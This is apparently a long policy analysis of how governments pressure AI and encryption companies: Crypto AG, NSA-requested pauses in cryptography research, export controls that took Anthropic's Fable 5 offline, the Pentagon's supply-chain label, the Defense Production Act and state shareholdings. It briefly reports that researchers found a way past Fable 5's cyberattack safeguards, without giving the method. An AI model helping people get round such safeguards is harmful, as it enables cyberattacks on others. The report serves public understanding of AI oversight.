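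The export rules still helped the NSA considerably. More than two decades passed between the publication of DES and the loosening of the rules in 2000, and for much of that time most people used weak encryption or none.

### Crypto AG, a company that spies owned

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million, each taking half. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their names. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the arrangement in 2020, using internal histories from the two agencies.

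The NSA helped design Crypto AG machines that looked secure but that American and German intelligence could break. More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, including Iran, India and Pakistan, and the intelligence agencies that owned the company also collected the profits. The United States could not have achieved this by law. It had no authority over a Swiss manufacturer, and an export ban would have kept secure machines from foreign governments without persuading them to buy weak ones. An open order to weaken the machines would have warned the customers. As owners, the agencies could choose the managers and approve the designs in secret.

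Even so, the owners had to deceive most of the company's engineers. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in machines that Syria was using. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who soon found flaws in the products, and the NSA worried that she was too clever not to discover the secret. The owners also disagreed with each other, because the Germans were uneasy about spying on allies. After Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992, the BND sold its half to the CIA, which kept the business until 2018.

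The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company and never became customers, so this control had limits even while it stayed secret. A government could not secretly control a listed AI developer in the same way, because it would have to disclose any stake above 5% of the voting shares.

A government can sometimes buy similar influence over a company without owning it. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the encryption company RSA $10 million to make a certain random-number generator the default in one of its products. Cryptographers suspected that the generator contained a hidden weakness the NSA could exploit. RSA, which was a listed company at the time of the reported deal, denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

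### Anthropic and OpenAI tell the government first

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, newer methods meant to withstand future quantum computers.

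Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. The lack of detail fed a week of alarming rumours, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

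Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES encryption. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

Anthropic had been listed for about two weeks when it made the joint statement, while OpenAI was still private and had put off its IPO until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The two companies behaved almost identically, but Anthropic had begun cooperating before it listed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's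 request. Anthropic's pause began in October, the month before its IPO. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and its parent company has been listed since 2004. Public shareholders therefore did not prevent this kind of cooperation, though three companies and one request are too few to show that listing never matters.

It's also hard to know how voluntary the pauses were. The sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering a requirement for security clearances and a right to see important findings first. A company that expects such rules has a reason to cooperate before they are imposed, and Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. On 8 December, the NSA responded to the reports by denying that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

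The companies accepted the secrecy but not the case for stopping research. In their statement, they pointed out that American laboratories were not the only ones doing this work, and they quoted no support for a longer pause. Sam Altman was more accommodating in a podcast the next day, saying that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Cooperation did less harm to the companies' business than it would have in the 1990s, when export rules blocked sales of technology companies' main products. A pause in code-breaking research still lets them sell chatbots. Both companies also depend on encryption to protect their own models and customers.

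The NSA may find it easier to control this research than it did in the 1970s, when a mathematician needed little more than paper and a university post. In 2026 it could reach much of the most advanced work by asking three companies. But *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that telling them to stop is unwise and won't work. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause could have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

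## What can a government order an AI company to do without owning it?

Three AI companies reportedly paused their code-breaking research in 2026 because the NSA asked them to. When a company refuses such a request, the government can restrict its sales, stop buying from it or try to compel it to work. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's exports, blacklisted it as a military supplier and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

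### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic's first Mythos model, released in April 2026, could combine the software flaws it found into working attacks, so the company offered it only to selected organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this arrangement damaged Washington's trust in the company. Officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked it to, but the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls.

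On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to trusted defenders, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of those safeguards. According to people familiar with Amazon, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he told that the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's, were a concern. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

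As a large shareholder in Anthropic, Amazon had a lot to lose from a harsh response. It's unclear whether Jassy expected one.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Talks failed, and a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country (a "deemed export"). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

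American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

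### How dangerous was the weakness?

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Amodei had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks compared the weakness to making a cyber weapon usable. Fortune (2026) reported that he also denied any link between the controls and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made that denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

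Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop every new release, because no developer could make a model completely immune to such techniques. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

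The available evidence mostly favours Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every one could reproduce the most serious result in the report. However, Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and ran the tests itself.

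Officials also had reason to worry about better techniques than this one. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a better technique might have given the public abilities that no other model offered. That is a good argument for demanding stronger safeguards, but a weaker one for setting a 90-minute deadline.

### Does export law cover access to a model?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires. The department had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep technology from foreign military-intelligence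 agencies.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Fable customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions from between 2009 and 2014 under which remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, so its members apparently doubted that existing law covered it.

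The government could reply that a competitor can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the export rules already deal with a similar risk. Giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The regulation on military intelligence doesn't fit the order well either, since it concerns particular countries such as Russia and China, while the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

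Rozenshtein still considered the government's authority plausible. It is strongest for the weights, and the law might also cover particular answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies, so a company usually has to show that officials lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the order a week after the suit began, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to cancel.

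Anthropic's ownership made no difference to any of these arguments. A licence requirement depends on the product and its recipient, so it would apply equally to a company with one owner or a million. Owning shares did not exempt foreign investors either. A Gulf state's fund is a foreign person under export law, even if it owns part of the company whose model it wants to use.

### What Anthropic agreed to

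On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious misuse, set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and contribute a significant amount of computing power. Lutnick's letter ending the controls referred to commitments to find and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a Reuters account carried by DW.

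Some of these promises continued work that Anthropic was already doing, and the company presented others as its own proposals. But it made them while its best products were off the market. An export order can only stop a company from supplying people, but by the end of this dispute the government had promises of early access, staff time and computing power, which it had no clear legal right to demand.

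The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the final letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore still has a reason to keep officials satisfied.

### The Pentagon as a dissatisfied customer

A customer can refuse to buy a product because it dislikes the terms, and the supplier can refuse to change them. Losing the Pentagon's business was by itself a weak threat to Anthropic, because the contract was worth only about one day of the company's revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

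In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded agreement by the 27th. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

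The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to interfere with a military operation. Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's weights and safeguards. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised concern that the software might stop working. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that officials had misunderstood the conversation and said it had no remote off switch.

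On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. After the deadline, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, both military contractors, to choose between the Pentagon and a company they partly owned. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power, so Anthropic could have lost far more than its contract.

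The formal supply-chain-risk labels that followed on 3 March had a narrower effect. The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| Legal basis | Court | First ruling | Main ruling | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military procurement law, section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked on 26 March | Unlawful, 27 August | An expected government appeal |
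| The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Left in force on 8 April | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, 13 October |

After the first rulings, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could still sell to other agencies, MeriTalk reported. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else.

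In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence for the government's actions, calling the official record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk. This made it hard to believe that officials really feared sabotage.

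The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it covers the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

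Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, so she thought the word should cover only deliberate and deceptive interference. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably apply the label to almost any AI supplier whose restrictions it considered unacceptable, because every developer updates its models. This gives the government more power over its suppliers than its spending alone would. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is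 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

But the label could not make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Ownership matters more here than for an export order, because someone at the company has to decide whether to give in. Founders or trustees with a public mission can accept lost sales that other shareholders might want to avoid. Such control would have helped a Cold War aircraft maker much less, because the company could not have survived without Pentagon contracts.

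### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to change a model?

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. The company still gets paid, and the Act protects it from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays to comply. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

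The clearest use of priority orders in AI would be to reserve computing power. If a developer had sold all its capacity and the Pentagon placed a priority order for a tenth of it, the developer would have to delay some commercial work. It would also have to pass the priority on to its suppliers, so a cloud company might have to put its other customers behind the military. The president can control the general distribution of a product to civilians only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption to the market. Advanced chips could meet that test during a war.

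The Act also lets officials demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Biden administration used these powers for its 2023 reporting rules, which Trump cancelled in January 2025. Another president could try to restore the rules without a new law. A developer might object that Congress intended the powers for studies of what industry could supply in an emergency, and that a permanent duty to report safety tests goes beyond that purpose.

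Forcing a company to change a model would be harder, and much would depend on the change:

- **Removing contract restrictions.** The Pentagon wanted the existing Claude on different terms. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its ban on certain uses is one of those terms, while the government could say that they cover only matters such as price and payment.
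- **Removing safeguards.** Anthropic already supplies Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials would have a fairly strong case for ordering a version that the company sells to other customers.
- **Retraining the model.** The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A version of Claude trained to choose and attack targets without human approval would arguably be a new product.

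These protections aren't firm, because the Act is broader than the regulations, which the government can rewrite. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors, a listed carmaker, to make ventilators, which it did not normally produce. General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the order did not test whether a company could refuse.

A dispute over an iPhone came closer to the problem of retraining. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. The order relied on a law from 1789. Apple argued that forcing it to write code violated the First Amendment. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case the next month, before a higher court could decide.

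Even if the government won in court, it would still need engineers willing to do the work, and it would struggle to tell whether a disappointing model resulted from a hard technical problem or a deliberate lack of effort. The company's legal duty to comply would not depend on who owns it, since the Act applies to both private and listed companies. State ownership would let officials replace the managers, but they would still need the engineers.

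### Thirty days of early access

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order on Fable, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It asks developers for early access to their most capable models so that officials can learn what a model could do in a cyberattack and prepare for its release. The early access period is 30 days, according to The Cairo Review. The order also created a clearinghouse for government agencies to coordinate their work on software flaws.

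An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't require a private company to hand over a model unless Congress or the Constitution already gives the president that power, and this order relies on the developer's consent. A developer may release a model even after officials have advised against it.

The Fable order made refusal riskier. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Another person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 later in June, it told the government which partners would receive the model and described the arrangement as a short-term step. Developers can still decline to give early access, but they know that officials may respond with an export order.

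Early access also gives a developer less protection than a licence would. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before launch, but officials still forced the model off the market three days after its release. A company with a formal licence could at least have pointed to the government's approval and demanded reasons for withdrawing it.

Shortly before the Fable order, Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous models, but wanted independent assessments and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress should set standards and a clear procedure. Such a law would give the government's power to stop a release a firmer legal basis, and make it harder for officials to use that power against a company they simply disliked.

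### When customers can go elsewhere

Export controls can work on a model that customers use over the internet, because the developer can cut off access. Anthropic could switch Fable off worldwide in under five hours because every customer depended on computers Anthropic controlled to run it. The R Street Institute is therefore too sweeping in arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Its reason is that inspectors can track machines by serial number but can't track software in the same way.

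The government has less control over what customers do next. Foreign governments and companies had been asking for access to Mythos to protect their own systems, and they now knew that Washington could withdraw a model in one evening. HSF Kramer (2026) warned that many international companies could lose access to critical American AI tools. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every system that used the restricted models and to prepare to block access or switch to another model. These preparations make it easier for companies to change suppliers, so each export order may leave them less dependent on the restricted supplier and make the next order less effective.

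There is little evidence that many customers left after the June order. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the quarter that began on the day Fable returned. Growth in the United States could have hidden losses abroad, but a mass departure would have been hard to miss. The outage lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime. American satellite makers faced restrictions for 15 years, which gave their customers much more time to find other suppliers.

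Open-weight models limit the government's power more permanently. Moonshot has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and neither Moonshot nor the US government can recall the copies people have already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign attacker could have used Kimi to get the result that worried officials, even while American companies had no access to Fable.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't impose new safeguards on downloaded copies. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable and apply it to every user at once, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. American export rules generally don't cover lawfully published technology, so the US government would have to stop a developer before it released the weights. It has no such authority over a Chinese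 company working in China.

Controls on chips still restrict how widely people can use an open model. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model quickly requires holding it in the memory of specialised chips. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes between them, enough for one copy with some left over for computation. An intelligence agency could easily obtain a machine of that size, but serving millions of people takes many thousands of chips.

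The value of an order against a closed model therefore depends partly on how far open models trail it. If they are six months behind, an order may delay wide access to an ability by about six months. Defenders can use that time to repair their software. The government could not extend the delay by buying Anthropic, because the open models would come from other developers.

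## What does a government gain by holding shares?

The US government took Anthropic's best models off the market and blacklisted the company without owning any of it. The Trump administration has nonetheless acquired stakes in more than 20 other companies since 2025, according to Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*. In June 2026 President Trump suggested that the government might also take stakes in the leading AI developers. The government's gain would depend on the kind of share it held.

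A passive stake gives the state a claim on profits, but the state promises not to vote independently. With a voting stake, the state votes as it likes and may get a seat on the board. A golden share usually earns nothing, but the company needs the state's consent for certain decisions.

Suppose an AI company has seven directors and pays $20 billion a year in dividends. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share, as at Anthropic, and the ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%. The state could hold any of the following:

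| What the state holds | Yearly dividend | Shareholder votes | Votes on the board | Decisions it can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares, passive | $1 billion | 2.5%, cast as the board recommends | None | None |
| 5% of the shares, with votes and one seat | $1 billion | 2.5%, cast freely | One of seven | None |
| One golden share | Nothing | None | None, unless it includes a seat | Every decision on an agreed list |

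A government that holds 5% of the shares carrying 49.9% of the votes has about 2.5% of the votes, and the founders outvote it by about twenty to one. A 5% stake carries no veto unless the company agrees to add one, although R Street calls OpenAI's proposed 5% stake a "golden share".

### Intel: a tenth of the company and almost no say

The Biden administration promised the chipmaker Intel up to $11 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The Trump administration suspended the payments in March 2025, after Intel had received roughly $2.2 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On 22 August Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares, 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department. In return, the government would release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, or $20.47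 a share.

Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no right to information. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must vote for the board's candidates and proposals, except in a few cases, such as when a proposal would break the agreement or damage the government's relationship with Intel. This mostly helps Intel's existing directors. If every shareholder votes, a group that wants to replace them needs the support of more than 55% of the other shares to reach a majority.

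The government also gave up some control it already had. The agreement released Intel from most of its duties under the main grant contract and cancelled the government's rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator complained to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that Intel had received the money "with no meaningful strings attached".

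One term does discourage Intel from selling control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's stake in that business falls below 51%, a warrant lets the government buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. On 2 December, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (Moadel, 2026) reported a share price of $59.68. At that price, the right to buy those shares would have been worth about $9.5 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the business, but the warrant, which expires after five years, makes a sale costly.

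The government has made a large paper profit on its Intel shares. They were worth about $36 billion in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion*, 2026). *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) put them at $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. At the 2 December price they were worth about $26 billion, nearly three times the value of the grants. But the government could not have sold at the June peak, because the agreement barred it from selling for a year after the deal closed in late August 2025. These figures include 158.7 million shares that Intel placed in escrow, to be released as it received payments from a military chip programme.

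Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit describe how the government got its shares in Intel. Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. The directors called the proposed terms unattractive in their minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

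The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants, and the Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the arrangement. A federal judge in Delaware was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. The government had its greatest leverage over Intel before it became a shareholder, when it was withholding money the company needed.

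Even a passive stake may bring some informal influence. Tan sought Washington's approval before a later sale of new shares, according to a Semafor report summarised in Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) CEO sought US blessing for Intel's secondary offering*. The terms Intel disclosed gave the government no right to approve such a sale. But Tan might have asked even if the government had held no shares, since the Commerce Department decides which chips Intel may export.

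### The golden share in US Steel

The government obtained its golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the business. It is a single Class G share, which the government cannot sell and which brings no economic benefit, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath.

Spotlight PA (2025) reported that US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shut factories, transfer production or jobs abroad, or reincorporate in another country. Lutnick said it also needs consent to reduce or delay $14 billion of planned investment. The government can also appoint one director.

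The charter gives these powers to Trump by name. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that it requires written consent from him or his representative while he is president. PublicSource reports that the Treasury and Commerce Departments hold the powers under any other president. David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

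The administration used the share within three months. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. The Associated Press reported that Lutnick told the company Trump would use the golden share to prevent this. US Steel reversed its decision, so Trump did not need to issue a formal veto. The White House credited the threat for the reversal in a statement quoted by Transport Topics (2025).

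In November, Trump appointed David Shapiro, the lawyer who had dealt with Intel, as a government director. He also authorised William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, to exercise the vetoes (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*).

A veto usually lets a government restrict a company, but a veto over closing a plant comes close to letting it direct the company, because the company has to keep the plant running. Nippon Steel, not the government, pays for that. But the golden share cannot make the plant profitable, and a company that loses enough money will eventually be unable to keep its promises, as happened with the uranium company USEC.

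A golden share in an AI developer could require the government's consent before the company published a model's weights, moved them abroad or sold itself. It could also cover releases to Americans, which export controls don't reach. But it would protect the state only against decisions its drafters had thought of, and the government could not use it to make engineers build a particular model.

A special share would also be hard to obtain. Britain kept special shares in arms companies when it privatised them, and Washington got one in US Steel because Nippon needed permission for a takeover. The US government never owned the AI developers, and Anthropic does not need approval for a sale. Anthropic's board and founders would have to agree to create the share, so officials would need something else to offer or threaten. In June 2026 Anthropic promised the government early access and computing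 power while its newest models were off the market, so a similar dispute might give officials enough leverage.

### The proposals for AI companies

Trump told reporters on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies, which he said would make the public "a partnership in this revolution". He did not specify a percentage, a price or voting rights. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for some time. In April, OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI.

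Reuters columnist Mike Dolan writes that early talks between officials and several AI companies centred on the companies giving up shares voluntarily. The government could then spend the returns on public purposes or pay them to households. By July, Altman's idea was for every leading developer to give 5% of its equity to American public funds, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

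Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much, along with votes and board seats that the government could use to block decisions it considers harmful. Under Anthropic's alternative, existing shareholders would keep their shares and the government would pay the public a dividend from tax revenue.

| Proposal | What the public would get | Votes for the state | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
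| Trump | Stakes of unspecified size | Unspecified | Under consideration in July 2026, without published terms |
| OpenAI | 5% of each leading developer | Unspecified | Very preliminary talks in July 2026 |
| Sanders | 50% of the largest developers | Yes, with board seats | A bill that Congress has not passed |
| Anthropic | A dividend paid out of taxes | None | A proposal |

None of these plans had made the government one of Anthropic's main owners by its IPO in November.

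Sanders's bill would transfer far more money than the other plans, but its 50% stake might come with less than half of the control. If the public fund received half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 25% of the general vote, and the founders would still have 50.1%. To give the fund control, the law would also have to override the founders' special share and the trust's right to elect most of the directors. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation and that calling it a tax does not make it constitutional.

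### Shares or taxes?

At the IPO price, 5% of Anthropic was worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year would give each person less than $9 a year. A 50% stake would raise that to just under $90, if the share price did not fall when the government took the stake. Stakes in several developers would add to this, but people who lost their jobs to AI could not live on the payments.

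The government already receives part of these companies' profits through the corporate income tax. A company with $100 of taxable profit pays $21 in federal tax, and a 5% stake in the remaining $79 is worth $3.95. Raising the tax rate from 21% to 25% would bring in another $4, almost the same amount. The tax would apply to every profitable company, including those that refused to give up shares, and Congress could change the rate later.

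Shares have an advantage over a tax on profits while a company is losing money, because the tax collects nothing. Lichtenberg cites internal projections that OpenAI will lose $14 billion in 2026, but its shares are already valuable because investors expect it to earn a lot later. A shareholder also benefits when the company's value rises, even if accountants reduce its taxable income.

But the public would also share the losses. The Treasury owned most of General Motors after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009, and it lost more than $10 billion on the rescue. The gain on Intel is therefore a poor guide to the average result, and it shrank by more than two-thirds between June and November 2026.

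Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks a small stake could still be a fair exchange for public help. Governments could ask for non-voting shares or warrants from companies that receive public computing power, energy support or defence contracts. India has reportedly considered a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI on this basis. Kalash adds that the state should negotiate guarantees that public services can keep using a model if its developer fails. A government can put such guarantees in a supply contract without owning shares.

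### Does a stake bring information and influence?

A shareholder does not automatically learn a company's secrets, as the terms of the US government's stake in Intel show. A government would learn more if it could appoint a director, who would read the board's papers and might hear about unreleased models. But directors must act in the company's interest and keep its confidences, so the director could not simply pass this information to the Pentagon. Officials would probably learn more about what a model can do by testing it themselves.

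If a government both held shares in an AI developer and tested its unreleased models, its officials would know things about the company that other investors did not. A public fund that then sold its shares might be profiting from inside information, so it would have to keep its managers away from the people who test models.

The French government's stake in the carmaker Renault shows how much influence a large voting stake can bring. Under a 2014 law, long-term shareholders in French companies, such as the state, get two votes per share unless shareholders reject the change with two-thirds of the votes at a meeting. Renault's board proposed rejecting it. In April 2015, according to R Street, France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%. Many shareholders don't vote, so a holder of 20% can cast close to a third of the votes at a meeting. The board's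 proposal failed because it won only about 60% of the votes.

If only the state's shares qualified for double votes, a 15% stake would carry 30 votes out of 115, or 26%. R Street exaggerates when it calls the result "limitless political control". Nissan, Renault's Japanese partner, objected, and France agreed that December to cap its votes on most matters. But the state remained influential. In June 2019 Fiat Chrysler withdrew an offer to merge with Renault after the government's representatives on the board asked for more time.

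France had this influence partly because its parliament had written the rule on double votes, without which the same shares would have carried half as many votes. Congress could also change the voting rules at American companies, but if it were willing to do that, it could pass a law about AI instead. Under Anthropic's existing rules, the founders could ignore even a 20% shareholder.

### When the regulator is also an owner

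A government that owns part of a company loses money when it restricts that company. If officials held 5% of Anthropic and an export order reduced its value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $7.5 billion. That is about 0.1% of annual federal spending, so the loss alone should not prevent an urgent order.

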